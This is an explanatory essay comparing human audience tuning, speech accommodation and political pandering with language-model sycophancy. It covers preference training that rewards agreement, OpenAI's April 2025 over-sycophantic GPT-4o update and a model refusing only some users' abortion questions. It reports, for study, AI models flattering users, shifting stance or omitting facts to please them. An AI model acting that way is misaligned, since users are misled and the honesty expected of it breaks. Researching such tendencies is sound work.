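# Audience Tuning and Political Pandering as Precedents for AI Systems That Tailor Their Answers

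## What it means to adapt a message to an audience

People change what they say according to who is listening. A doctor explains a diagnosis differently to a colleague than to the patient, and a candidate may describe the same tax in almost entirely different terms to a business association and a trade union. Social psychologists, linguists, survey researchers and political scientists have all studied this behaviour, mostly in separate literatures and under different names. The umbrella term is tailoring, which covers any change a speaker makes to a message because of who receives it.

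Tailoring has recently become a practical issue for AI too. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, programs that generate text, and write a new answer for each person, usually in a private conversation. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, tested six such systems in 7,500 scripted conversations and found that some changed their answers on abortion according to the user's apparent politics. Developers train these models partly on human approval, so their position is a little like that of a politician who depends on votes. How similar they are depends on what exactly they change for different listeners.

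### Four things that can change with the listener

Suppose a shop owner and a shop worker ask a town councillor, on the same afternoon, whether the minimum wage should rise. The councillor has read the research and concluded that a modest rise would increase most low-paid workers' earnings but reduce hours for some of them, and that it is worth having on balance.

She can change her style while making the same claims to both people. She talks to the owner about payroll and margins and to the worker about take-home pay and shifts, and she may pick up the owner's clipped manner and the worker's jokes.

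She can also change which facts she selects and emphasizes. She knows perhaps ten relevant facts and has time for three. She tells the owner that hours may fall and that a government can phase in a rise over several years, and she tells the worker what a full-time week would pay. Everything she says is true, and both learn that she supports the rise. Much of this is good service, since the two have different things at stake and in effect asked different questions. But if the worker would have cared that hours might fall and leaves without knowing it, the councillor has still given a false picture.

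A change in her stated position is easier to recognise. If she tells the owner that the rise is a bad idea and tells the worker that she supports it, the two answers contradict each other, and at least one of them is not what she thinks.

Finally, the councillor's own belief can change. Suppose most of the people who visit her are shop owners. After a year of telling them that the rise is a bad idea, she believes it herself, although she has seen no new evidence. Psychologists call this drift toward one's own adjusted message the saying-is-believing effect. It makes tailoring harder to detect, because she now sincerely gives the owner and the worker the same answer. Comparing her answers would have exposed the tailoring a year earlier, but now only a record of her former view would show that it had changed.

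Evidence about one of these levels does not carry over to another. For example, speakers match each other's accents, but that is no reason to think they would reverse a judgement to please someone. Language models present a further difficulty because their style, emphasis and stated position are all visible in the text, but researchers dispute whether a model has anything that should be called a belief.

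### Lying, tact, persuasion and pandering

A ban on lying would still allow a good deal of tailoring, because philosophers usually define lying narrowly. On the standard definition, set out in *Lying and Deception*, a person lies when she says something she believes to be false with the intent to deceive, though several philosophers now doubt that the intent is necessary. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, lying also requires an utterance, so nobody can lie by omission. By this standard, the councillor lies when she tells the owner that she opposes the rise, but not when she leaves the lost hours out of her answer to the worker. Once she has talked herself into agreeing with the owner, telling him that she opposes the rise is no longer a lie either.

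AI developers' rules against deception cover more than false statements. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public statement of how its models should behave, uses "lying by omission" to mean deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), the corresponding document for Claude, rules out creating false impressions through selective emphasis or technically true statements. Both companies also forbid white lies, which most people allow themselves.

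These rules allow tact, within limits. Anthropic gives the example of someone whose pet died of a preventable illness asking whether they could have done something differently. The model should not necessarily claim that nothing could have been done. It can point out that hindsight brings a clarity the person lacked at the time, and that their grief reflects how much they cared. Anthropic describes the aim as being "diplomatically honest rather than dishonestly diplomatic". On this account, a tactful answer can use a gentle style and choose its emphasis kindly, but it should not leave the listener with a false belief. This limit is hard to apply, because a grieving owner who hears only about hindsight may well conclude that nothing could have been done.

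A persuader tries to change the listener's view, whereas a speaker who adopts the listener's view changes her own, or at least what she says. A persuader can also adapt to the listener, as when the councillor wants the owner's support for the rise and picks arguments that shop owners tend to find convincing. The owner can persuade her too. If he opens his books and shows that the rise would close the shop, she has good reason to change her answer, and doing so shouldn't count as pandering.

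*Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026), a paper on reducing sycophancy in language models, formalizes this last point as two conditions. Pressure independence means that, with the question and evidence held fixed, the model's distribution of answers stays the same however strong the claim of authority in a message. Evidence responsiveness means that the distribution changes when the evidence in the conversation supports the opposite position. A model that ignored everything would meet the first condition but fail the second.

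In political science, pandering means choosing what the audience favours despite having private information that it is against the audience's interest. The councillor panders if she has seen confidential figures showing that this particular rise would cost most of the town's shop workers their jobs, and backs it anyway because shop workers like the idea. Her support counts as pandering because of what she privately knows. She need not tell a second audience something different, and she need not lie if she just votes for the rise and keeps quiet. *Individual accountability, collective decision-making*, a study of politicians who deliberate in private, describes a version in which they misrepresent such evidence to their colleagues so that the group adopts the popular policy.

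### Sycophancy

AI researchers usually call the problem sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or consistency. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) traces the word to the Greek for "fig" and "to show", and gives its ordinary meaning as servile or insincere flattery, especially to gain favour. Early uses in AI were loose. The descriptions collected in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) include one from 2021 about people who will do whatever makes you happy in the short term, and one from 2022 about models that repeat back a user's preferred answer. The definition that later became popular describes answers that follow the user's beliefs over the truth.

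*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) offers a more exact test, with three conditions that must all hold. The user must give a cue, such as a belief or a self-description; the answer must shift toward that cue; and the shift must damage what the paper calls epistemic integrity, for instance by dropping relevant alternatives or leaving a doubtful premise unexamined. Suppose a user writes that she owns a shop and that minimum-wage rises always destroy jobs, then asks for an opinion on the next one. A model that replies that the rise is a mistake, and leaves out the research pointing the other way, meets all three conditions. A model that grants that payroll is a real worry for a small shop, and then lays out the mixed evidence, is being warm but does not meet the third condition.

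The test can catch even answers that contain no false statement. But somebody must judge whether the damage occurred, and Li and colleagues have so far tried the procedure only in a pilot with 48 items. OpenAI's rule is easier to check. Under the Model Spec of October 2025, the factual content of an answer should not vary with the phrasing of the question, and the model may empathise with a user's stance but should not change its own solely to agree. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record an August 2026 revision that clarifies, among other things, how assistants should handle false premises.

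Sycophancy and tailoring overlap but are not the same. Timoneda found that Claude answered strongly conservative users' questions about abortion 35 percent of the time and almost never answered anyone else's, yet its answers did not move toward the conservatives' views. This is tailoring, since the treatment depends on the user, but it is hardly flattery. A judge can often spot sycophancy in a single conversation, without comparing users. Anthropic did this with an automatic classifier that checked whether Claude was willing to push back, held steady when challenged, kept praise proportionate and spoke frankly. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, the company reported sycophantic behaviour in 9% of the conversations it examined, in which people had asked Claude for personal guidance.

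*Complacent, Not Sycophantic* (2026) argues that "complacent" is a better word for language models than "sycophantic", because a sycophant fawns on someone important to gain an advantage, and models have no interests and no concept of advantage. This objection doesn't affect the measurements, because none of the tests above measures motive. It is a stronger objection to the comparison with people, since theories of political pandering typically begin with an official who wants to keep office. If a model wants nothing, the pressure toward agreement has to come from somewhere else.

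### How training on approval can teach agreement

The likeliest source is the way developers train the models. A model first learns to predict the next piece of text in very large collections of writing, and then learns from examples to answer questions instead of merely continuing them. Preference-based training comes after that. It trains the model to produce answers that human raters, or a model of them, prefer, and in Timoneda's account it goes as follows:

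1. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, typically between four and nine.
2. Human raters rank the answers from best to worst. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI system, the prompts numbered about 33,000.
3. A second model, the reward model, learns from these rankings to give any answer a score.
4. The developer adjusts the original model so that its answers score highly.

Variants exist. Some developers skip the separate reward model, and many now let another AI system do part of the rating.

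In the third step, the common Bradley–Terry model gives the probability that raters prefer answer A to answer B as 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are their scores. Equal scores give A a 50 percent chance, and a one-point lead gives it about 73 percent. In the fourth step, the developer wants the model to earn high scores but stay close to its starting point. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses the ideal solution to this trade-off, in which each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(β × score), where β measures how hard the developer pushes for high scores.

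Suppose that in 60 percent of comparisons, raters prefer an answer that agrees with a mistaken user to one that corrects the user, and that the starting model agrees 30 percent of the time. With β at 1, the trained model agrees about 39 percent of the time. With β at 5, it agrees about 76 percent of the time, so a mild preference among raters becomes the model's usual behaviour. If the starting model agrees only 1 percent of the time, the trained model still agrees only about 7 percent of the time with β at 5. The danger is therefore greatest when the starting model already gives both kinds of answer fairly often.

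Shapira and colleagues offer two reasons why raters might favor answers that agree with the user. Such an answer may feel more supportive, even to a rater who does not share the user's belief, or the rater may hold the same misconception as the user. Earlier work by Sharma and colleagues did not settle the cause, but it found that raters were more likely to prefer answers matching the user's views, after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities. Comparing raters with one another may not reveal this bias, because raters who share it will agree. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes this point about a different bias, one that arises from the conditions under which raters work, but the same reasoning applies here.

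Shapira and colleagues also measured how often reward models score agreement above correction. They took many factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. Picking the best-scoring answer from larger and larger batches made agreement more common on those prompts and rarer on the others. Preference-based training therefore pushed toward correction on most of these prompts, but it still rewarded agreement with about a third of users' mistakes, which is a large share.

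*SpecEval* (2025) notes that an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model excessively sycophantic, contrary to the company's own Model Spec. In OpenAI's account, which the software developer Simon Willison quoted on his blog, the company released the update after trials with a small number of users suggested that they liked it, even though some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off.

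The leaning that matters here is towards agreement with the user, whichever side of a debate the user takes. Shapira and colleagues point out that this leaning can reward agreement with opposite stances on the same topic, so a training set with as many shop owners as shop workers would not cancel the effect. The model could learn to tell each of them what they already think, without any wish to please. Similarly, voters who re-elect whoever agrees with them may fill a council with people who tell them what they already think, whatever the councillors' motives. What do the human precedents predict about a speaker shaped by approval, and what has restrained such speakers? The second question may be harder to carry over to AI, because a shop owner and a shop worker in the same town can compare what a councillor told them, while two users of an assistant ordinarily never see each other's conversations.

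## Adapting how one speaks: accommodation and audience design

Style looks like the most harmless thing the town councillor can change between talking to the shop owner and talking to the shop worker. In the 1970s, the social psychologist Howard Giles began working out why people change their style, and his answers grew into communication accommodation theory. In this theory, a speaker converges when she moves her way of speaking toward the listener's and diverges when she moves away from it. Keeping her own way of speaking is called maintenance.

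Giles first supposed that speakers converge to win approval, and that they converge more the more they want it. *Language style as audience design* (Bell, 1984), which remains the main linguistic account of the subject, reports that some experiments found this. People also reuse each other's words for efficiency, because once two people have settled on a name for something, neither has to work out what the other means. *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026) reviews experiments in which speakers reused their partner's words more when the partner was a non-native speaker or a computer they believed to be unsophisticated. Speakers were probably not seeking the computer's approval.

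Divergence usually has to do with group loyalty. In an experiment by Bourhis and Giles that Bell describes, Welsh people speaking English broadened their Welsh accents when a speaker with a prestigious English accent disparaged the Welsh language.

Giles and Smith found that listeners may react badly to a speaker who converges too much, because they feel patronized or suspect the speaker is trying to win their favor. Speakers can also converge toward the way they assume a listener talks, even when the assumption is wrong. Beebe had the same people talk to two native speakers of standard Thai, one of them ethnically Chinese. With the ethnically Chinese listener, they shifted toward Chinese-influenced vowels, though that listener did not use them. Some people make a similar mistake when they speak loudly and in baby talk to anyone over eighty.

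### The wider audience

Linguists in the 1970s mostly followed William Labov in explaining style by how much attention speakers pay to their own speech, with more attention making it more formal. Bell argued that speakers respond mainly to other people, and he ranked those people by their place in the conversation. The addressee is the person spoken to. An auditor is an accepted member of the group whom the speaker is not addressing at that moment. An overhearer is outside the conversation but known to be within earshot, such as a diner at the next table. An eavesdropper is someone whose presence the speaker doesn't know about.

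Bell hypothesized that each role, from addressee to auditor to overhearer to eavesdropper, affects style less than the one before it. He drew on Bickerton's recordings in Hawaii of a man called Sailor, who moved between creole and standard English. Sailor's speech shifted toward the standard by an average of 62 percent when he talked to Bickerton instead of a friend, and by 29 percent when Bickerton joined a group of Sailor's friends. In Thelander's Swedish recordings, the shift was 28 percent when a stranger was the addressee and 12 percent when a stranger was an auditor. Bell had no such figures for overhearers. Eavesdroppers cannot affect style because the speaker is unaware of them.

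Speakers sometimes change their style on their own initiative, talking as if to an absent group rather than responding to anyone present. Bell calls this referee design, and he calls the group's members referees. The Welsh speakers who broadened their accents did this with their own group, and British pop singers who sing in an American accent do it with a group they don't belong to. Bell thinks such shifts work only because people already associate the style with a certain kind of person.

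Bell's best-known evidence comes from radio news in Auckland. Two stations of New Zealand's public broadcaster, YA and ZB, shared studios and newsreaders, so the same person might read the same news on both. YA had the higher-status audience. Bell counted how often the readers voiced a "t" between vowels, so that "better" sounds closer to "bedder". According to Hoenisch, in *Sociolinguistics of the News Media*, all four readers he compared did so more often on ZB, typically by 15 percent. Topic, setting and speaker were constant, and it is implausible that the readers paid systematically more attention to their speech on one station than on the other. Bell later called the arrangement a natural "matched guise", after the experiments in which one speaker performs in two voices.

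Hoenisch objects that a station may have a house style, and may use it to attract an audience instead of responding to the one it has. That is a fair point about contractions such as "isn't", which style guides often regulate, but he accepts that they are much less likely to regulate the pronunciation of "t". Bell adds that the newsreaders on YA were moving toward the British prestige accent, which most of their listeners did not have but regarded as the right way to read the news. The newsreaders were therefore adapting to the audience's idea of a good newsreader, not imitating how the audience spoke.

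Coupland recorded an assistant at a Cardiff travel agency talking face to face with clients of six occupational classes, and measured the same voiced "t". The clients' use of it ranged from 0 percent among professionals to 80 percent among unskilled workers, and the assistant's ranged from 26 percent with professionals to 67 percent with unskilled workers. Bell calculated from Coupland's data that she moved on average about 55 percent of the way from her usual speech to that of clients in the three classes below her own. With the two classes above her, her shifts were slight and inconsistent, and half of them were away from the clients' speech.

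Bell attributes the assistant's flexibility to her job, since a salesperson has to win people over. This fits the approval motive but doesn't explain why she made so little effort with the higher-status clients. Evidence from one assistant also cannot settle the matter. Familiarity mattered too, as she dropped about 60 percent of her h's with colleagues and never more than 35 percent with any class of client.

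### Where style becomes content

These figures give no evidence that the speakers changed their claims. The newsreaders read out the same news, and how an assistant pronounces "t" doesn't affect the price of a flight. It is harder to tell whether a change in wording also changes the claim.

Suppose the councillor talks about "illegal" immigrants with one resident and "undocumented" immigrants with another, matching each resident's own usage. She may only want to be understood, and she may quote the same figures to both. The two terms refer to the same people, but "illegal" stresses a breach of the law and "undocumented" a lack of papers, and many listeners treat the choice as a sign of which side the speaker is on. Each resident could leave thinking that she agrees with them. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) calls the equivalent in language models perspective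 sycophancy, in which a model excessively mirrors the user's viewpoint and may adopt an ideological lens without explicitly endorsing it. Researchers have also swapped contested terms in prompts to see whether a model's answer changes.

Whether the borrowed word misleads depends on what else she says. If she tells both residents plainly what she thinks immigration policy should be, she can use either term and neither resident will mistake her position. If she says nothing about policy, the word is their only evidence of her position, so it functions as a statement of it.

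Simplification raises a similar problem. A doctor might tell a colleague that a painkiller is safe at normal doses except in patients with hepatic impairment. She could say "liver disease" to a patient and change only the style, but if she says only that the drug is safe at normal doses, she changes the content by leaving out the exception. The omission makes no practical difference to a patient with a healthy liver, but it could matter a great deal to a heavy drinker who has never had a liver test, and the doctor may not know which patient she has. Beebe's experiment suggests that speakers readily act on a guess about the listener. A doctor who guesses that a patient can't cope with exceptions is over-accommodating, and the harm goes beyond irritation because the patient loses a fact he could have understood and used.

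Speakers also sometimes have to address two groups at once. When the groups differ in language, speakers can often find a form that serves both. Dorian found that Gaelic-speaking bilinguals in East Sutherland, Scotland, almost always switched to English when even one person who spoke only English joined them, and they could do so without changing what they were saying.

Jimmy Carter managed this less well in a *Playboy* interview during his 1976 presidential campaign. At the end, he dropped his careful manner and talked to the interviewer, Robert Scheer, about lust in words such as "screw" and "shack up". Bell argues that this suited Scheer, the addressee, and the magazine's readers, who were in effect auditors. It did not suit the rest of the country, which was bound to overhear a candidate in an election year, or the religious supporters who would never have opened the magazine. Carter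 could have avoided the trouble by speaking more formally. A change of style would not help a councillor whose two audiences want opposite answers on raising the minimum wage, because no accent or vocabulary would let her both support and oppose it.

### Whether language models adopt their users' style

Language models converge on their users more than people do, as measured by the words they repeat. In *Do language models accommodate their users?*, Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025) had sixteen open models write one speaker's turns, from the sixth turn onward, in existing dialogues from radio interviews, film scripts and everyday conversation. They then compared each reply with the one the human had given at that point. In 79 percent of the 48 combinations of model and dialogue collection, the model repeated significantly more of the previous speaker's words than the human did.

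Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, then looked at real conversations with ChatGPT, using a measure from earlier research on people:

convergence = P(reply contains the feature, given that the previous message did) − P(reply contains the feature)

ChatGPT scored 0.442 for common nouns, meaning that it was on average 44 percentage points more likely to use a noun when the user had just used it than in general. Users scored 0.141 toward ChatGPT, slightly above the 0.10 to 0.13 that people scored toward each other in two collections of human dialogue. For function words such as pronouns and articles, which people mostly choose without thinking, ChatGPT scored 0.068 and users 0.035. The gap between ChatGPT and users appeared in all eight languages that Blevins tested. These conversations were with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now old models.

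Some of this is probably not accommodation. A user who asks about a contract will get an answer about contracts, and the score for nouns counts that as convergence. Similarly, Eberstadt (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap*, found that models trained to follow instructions shared more grammatical rules with the previous speaker than the human replies did, but their replies also contained more grammatical structure, and so had more chances to overlap. Once Eberstadt held the amount of structure constant, the models reused no more rules than people did.

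The result is nearly the opposite when researchers exclude copied words and look at dialect. For *Answering in the User's Variety*, Kou, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 287 requests, each in several varieties of English, and scored only the parts of each reply that did not repeat the request. A score of 0 means that a model answers the dialect and standard versions alike, and 1 means that its answers differ as much as the requests do. For one open model, OLMo-2-7B, convergence on British spelling fell from 0.17 before post-training to 0.06 after preference-based training, and convergence on informal English fell from 0.41 to 0.01. Convergence on African American English started at only 0.02 and fell to almost nothing, although the model could produce many features of that dialect when asked. Formal requests, however, still got more formal replies.

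A model may repeat a user's nouns and still answer nearly everyone in the same standard English. This is more like a house style than the travel assistant's speech. When Labov asked sales staff in three New York department stores the same question, their pronunciation varied with the status of each store's usual customers, even though the actual customer was always Labov. Bell reads this as speech aimed at an ideal client. For a model, the ideal client would be whoever wrote the example answers and rated the outputs. The comparison holds less well as a conversation goes on. Bell supposed that sales staff would begin to adapt to the real customer after a few exchanges, but Blevins found no consistent change in ChatGPT's convergence from turn to turn.

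The training behind these uniform replies favoured some users' dialects over others. Kou and colleagues compared how each training step changed the probability of two replies with the same content, one that matched the user's dialect and one that didn't. After they adjusted for how likely the replies already were, the preference stage favoured matching British and Australian spelling over matching African American English and Singlish in all ten families of open models. People likewise tend to converge toward the higher-status variety, although the travel assistant did not. But the ranking by prestige was already present in OLMo-2-7B before post-training, so raters can't be its only source. Prestige doesn't explain everything either, since five deployed chatbots partly matched Nigerian Pidgin but hardly ever matched African American English. In *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects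 in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026), models played high- and low-status speakers. All except the GPT models coordinated their language with their partner's, but status made only a weak difference.

Picking up a user's style and agreeing with the user seem to be separate tendencies. If they were one, training on approval should strengthen both, but Blevins and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models generally converged less than the same models before that training, and in Kou's study the preference stage reduced convergence on informal English in all ten model families. Shapira and colleagues, however, found that reward models favoured agreement with about a third of users' mistakes. This evidence is indirect, because the studies used different models and none scored style and agreement in the same replies, but it suggests that a model's chattiness is a poor guide to whether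 it will give way to the user on a question of fact.

The two may still combine in their effect on the user. *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025) distinguishes a chatbot's stance from its demeanour. When the demeanour was neutral, users found a chatbot more authentic and trusted it more if it moved toward their opinion than if it kept its original stance. Augustin and colleagues, cited by Eberstadt, propose that linguistic alignment and sycophancy may occur together when a chatbot helps build up a user's delusions, but this is still a hypothesis.

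*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) comes closer to the cause of agreement, finding that a model represents a user's stated opinion several layers of processing before it retrieves an answer, and that the opinion then biases what it retrieves. Such an experiment could also test whether agreement is separable from style, by presenting the same mistaken opinion in formal English, slang and dialect. If the model agreed equally often in each, its agreement would depend on the user's opinion rather than the style in which it was expressed.

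## Fitting a message to a listener's attitude, and remembering it that way

In audience tuning, a speaker shapes the content of a message to fit the attitude she knows or presumes the listener holds. If a councillor hears that a colleague likes the new clerk, she will probably mention how careful he is and leave out how slow he is. In 1978, the psychologists Higgins and Rholes found that speakers who tune a message in this way later remember the person more as they described him than as they first learned about him. This was the first demonstration of the saying-is-believing effect, and researchers still use versions of the experiment.

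### The standard experiment

Echterhoff, Higgins and Groll (2005), in *Audience-Tuning Effects on Memory*, ran the experiment with students in Cologne, in these steps:

1. The experimenter asks a student to read about a man called Michael and then describe him, without giving his name, to another student called Armin. Armin supposedly knows Michael and has to pick him out from about 30 people.
2. The experimenter mentions in passing that Armin likes Michael, or that he doesn't.
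3. The student reads six short passages about Michael's behaviour. The researchers chose passages that readers were about equally likely to take well or badly.
4. The student writes the description.
5. After ten minutes on an unrelated task, the student writes down the original passages from memory, as close to word for word as possible.

Armin is fictional, so the researchers can vary his attitude and keep everything else about him the same. One passage from these experiments describes a man who has few contacts outside business and feels no need to rely on anyone. A reader could call him independent or aloof. Two coders who do not know what the student heard about Armin rate the tone of each description and each recollection from −5 to +5.

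The descriptions averaged +1.00 when Armin liked Michael and −0.86 when he didn't. Among students who then heard that Armin had recognised Michael, the recollections averaged +0.84 and −0.63 respectively, a gap that Echterhoff and his co-authors put at 1.23 standard deviations. With a gap of that size, a randomly chosen student whose listener liked Michael would have a more favourable memory of him than one whose listener didn't about 80 percent of the time. The shift is still mild on an 11-point scale. Students tilted an account that was open to either reading rather than inventing a different person.

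Higgins and Rholes had participants read an essay about a man called Donald and write a message about him to a listener whose attitude they knew. Their memories of the essay matched their messages, even when they first tried to recall it two weeks later. Another group read the same essay, knew the listener's attitude and expected to write a message, but never did, and their memories showed no such bias. The bias apparently depended on writing the message, not just on knowing the listener's attitude.

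People usually form an impression first and learn what the listener thinks afterwards. Kopietz, Hellmann and colleagues (2010), in *Shared-Reality Effects on Memory*, give the example of a professor who has watched a student in class before she finds out that a colleague likes him. In a pilot study with 37 people, they revealed the listener's attitude only after participants had finished reading, and found a memory bias of 1.24 standard deviations, about the same as in Cologne. The attitude can therefore change how people reconstruct what they have already read, even if it did not affect the reading itself.

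### Shared reality

Researchers first explained the effect by the way memory handles information. In 1992 Higgins proposed a social cause instead, and Higgins, Rossignac-Milon and Echterhoff (2021) hold that the evidence since then has supported him. On this account, speakers adopt the tuned version when it gives them a shared reality with the listener, meaning the experience of having the same inner state as another person about something in the world. Echterhoff, Higgins and Levine (2009), in *Shared Reality*, set four conditions for it:

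1. The two people have the same belief, feeling or judgement, and not merely the same outward behaviour. A girl whose brother copies her nodding along to a song feels mocked.
2. The inner state is about the same thing. Someone who is sad because a friend is in pain does not share the friend's sadness about his wife leaving.
3. The match comes from suitable motives. Speakers may want to find out what the thing is really like, which the paper calls an epistemic motive, and they may also want to feel connected to the other person, a relational motive. Agreeing in order to get a favour does not count.
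4. The speaker feels that the match has succeeded. She can be wrong about this, since only her own experience counts.

Under this theory, the essay's ambiguity matters because it leaves the student unsure what to make of Michael. Armin knows Michael and has an opinion of him, so describing Michael in Armin's terms gives the student a firmer view. If this is right, the bias should vanish when the student has reason to think that the connection with the listener failed, or doesn't regard the listener as someone to share a view with.

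The 2005 experiments tested both predictions. In one, the experimenter told half the students, after they had sent their descriptions, that Armin had failed to recognise Michael. In the other, Armin was either a fellow university student or a trainee at a hairdressing school, a group that students in a pretest had neither liked much nor felt similar to. The average tone of recall was as follows:

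| Listener | Speakers | Listener liked Michael | Listener disliked Michael |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised Michael | 32 | +0.84 | −0.63 |
| Failed to recognise Michael | 33 | +0.16 | 0.00 |
| Fellow university student | 33 | +0.91 | −0.82 |
| Trainee hairdresser | 33 | +0.75 | +0.29 |

The failed identification nearly erased the bias, although the students had already written equally slanted messages. The result for the hairdresser is less clear, because recall still leaned towards the listener's attitude by nearly 0.4 standard deviations, and 33 people are too few to distinguish a bias of that size from none. The students also slanted their descriptions less for the hairdresser, with a gap of 2.24 points between the approving and disapproving versions, compared with 3.21 for the fellow student. That difference in tuning was not statistically significant, but it may account for part of the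 difference in memory.

### Tuning for money or out of politeness

A politician has more to gain from agreeing with people than a student describing Michael does, so it matters whether tuning a message still biases memory when the speaker has an ulterior motive. In experiments published in 2008, which Echterhoff and colleagues review in their 2009 paper, some speakers earned money for matching the listener's attitude and others had to entertain the listener with a caricature. Both groups tuned their messages even more strongly than speakers in the standard experiment, but their memories showed no bias. They also put less trust in the listener's view and in their own message. Speakers who were bluntly told to describe Michael positively or negatively showed no memory bias either.

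The result for blunt instructions is somewhat uncertain. In *Communication effects on memory and judgment* (2002), Todorov also told some speakers explicitly to match the listener. Echterhoff and colleagues reported in 2005 that this removed the bias from his speakers' impressions of the person but not from their memories. Todorov's finding conflicts with the later one, which the shared reality account depends on.

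Tuning a message to be polite seems to affect memory much as tuning it for payment does. When German students described Michael to a Turkish listener, they tuned as much as they did for a German one and more often reported making an active effort to adapt, but their memories stayed unbiased. The researchers suggest that the students were trying to appear courteous and unprejudiced. Speakers in *You Are the One I Want to Communicate With!* did not tune at all to a listener they had reason to find undesirable. So people do not always tune to be polite, and whether they do probably depends on how obliged the experiment makes them feel.

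An out-group listener with some special authority can still influence a speaker's memory. In *Shared Reality in Intergroup Communication* (2017), Echterhoff, Kopietz and Higgins found that the memory bias returned among German speakers when the Turkish listener had relevant expertise, or when three Turkish listeners all held the same opinion. In *Adjusting shared reality*, the same three researchers found no memory effect with an out-group listener when the experimenter only reported that the message had worked.

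A listener's expertise does not always increase their influence on the speaker's memory, however. In a 2009 experiment, students described an employee either to a student temp or to a member of the company's board, who clearly knew more about assessing staff. The students tuned their descriptions to the attitudes of both listeners, but only the temp's attitude affected their memories. They also trusted the temp more, on a measure that combined confidence in the listener's judgement with willingness to be close to them. This is evidence against a simpler explanation of the effect, that students defer to whoever is better informed. But it is hard to reconcile with the finding that expertise restores the influence of an out-group listener, unless expertise matters only when it also produces trust.

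These results suggest that the councillor could tell shop owners what they want to hear purely for their votes and still remember accurately what the research on the minimum wage found. She would be at more risk with people she likes and sees as her own kind, especially on a question she is unsure about. Kopietz and colleagues tested the role of uncertainty by giving speakers false feedback on how well they judged other people. Speakers told they were poor judges tuned more and remembered Michael in line with their message, while those told they were good judges did not. Real politicians have mixed motives, and someone may start agreeing with a group for its votes and later come to trust it. None of these experiments lasted long enough to observe that. Whether a language model can come to believe what it has said is a separate question, since its training consists largely of reward.

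### Rival explanations

Higgins and Rholes originally suggested that a speaker stores two versions of Donald, one from the essay and one from the message, and that the essay version fades faster. A related proposal is that speakers who write a favourable description rehearse the favourable details and forget the others. Neither account explains why bad news about the listener's success mattered, because the students who heard it had already rehearsed and stored the same slanted message as everyone else. Better memory for the essay doesn't explain why paid speakers escaped the bias either, since speakers with ulterior motives, if anything, reproduced fewer of its details correctly.

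Speakers might instead recall a phrase from their own message and attribute it to the essay. The 2008 experiments tested this by asking speakers whether short statements came from the essay or from their own message. Across three studies, speakers without the memory bias were no better at telling the two apart than speakers with it.

Dissonance is a more serious rival. On this theory, a person who has said something at odds with her beliefs feels discomfort and removes it by changing the belief, unless something like a large payment excuses what she said. Dissonance theory therefore also predicts the result for paid speakers, so the payment experiment cannot distinguish it from shared reality. Echterhoff and his co-authors argue instead from the speakers who slanted a message and then learned that it had failed. These speakers should have felt more dissonance, yet they showed no bias. They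 also point out that the bias grew with trust in the listener. Dissonance theory predicts the opposite, because a speaker who trusts the listener's view has little reason to feel that she misrepresented anything.

The argument from trust is the stronger of the two. A defender of the dissonance explanation could answer the other by saying that a message that failed to identify anyone did no harm, so the speaker had less to justify. The researchers add that tuning to an out-group should cause more dissonance than tuning to one's own group, but this argument is weaker still, because wanting to be polite to a stranger also gives the speaker an excuse.

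Memory processes are still part of the explanation. *Biased retellings of events yield biased memories* found that slanted retellings also changed speakers' own impressions of a character. Todorov found that the listener's attitude affected memory through the speaker's description. In the first Cologne experiment, the tone of the message still predicted the tone of recall after failure, with a correlation of 0.49 against 0.63 after success, although a student's own feelings about Michael would influence both message and recall. Wagner and Echterhoff now say that such memory biases often result from cognitive processes and people's motives together. The wish to share a view may make details that fit it easier to retrieve. Fayyaz (2025) has reproduced the effects of audience tuning in a computer model of memory that reconstructs events from stored traces.

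Researchers also seldom measure shared reality directly in these experiments. They often infer it from the memory bias, so using shared reality to explain that bias is circular. The main independent evidence is how much speakers say they trust the listener. The hairdresser experiment measured this with a single question about whether one can trust Armin's judgement of other people. Speakers who trusted him more showed more bias, but the test of whether trust accounted for the difference between the two groups fell just short of the usual standard (p = 0.09). Pooled analyses of the 2008 experiments were much clearer: trust predicted the bias, while measures of rehearsal, retrieval and source confusion did not. Trust is therefore well supported as part of the explanation, but the experiments have not established each of the four conditions, which are better understood together as a definition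 that has guided useful experiments.

### Two listeners who disagree

The councillor talks to both the shop owner and the shop worker, and an experiment with one listener cannot show whose version she will remember. In *Shared Reality Effects of Tuning Messages to Multiple Audiences*, Pinelli, Davachi and Higgins (2022) gave each speaker two listeners. The 151 participants, all Columbia University students, read four ambiguous, four favourable and four unfavourable passages about a man called James. The cover story was that James had spent about a month in a 30-member online chat group, and that two other members, one who liked him and one who disliked him, were waiting at their computers to guess who the messages described. Each participant wrote to both, in random order.

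Participants tuned their messages to each listener. The first message averaged +1.62 for the listener who liked James and −0.41 for the one who disliked him, and the second averaged +1.74 and −0.97. Tuning was not noticeably weaker in the second message, even though participants had just written the opposite to someone else. About ten minutes after the second message, the experimenters told each participant that one listener had identified James and the other had not, choosing at random which listener had succeeded. The participants then recalled the original passages.

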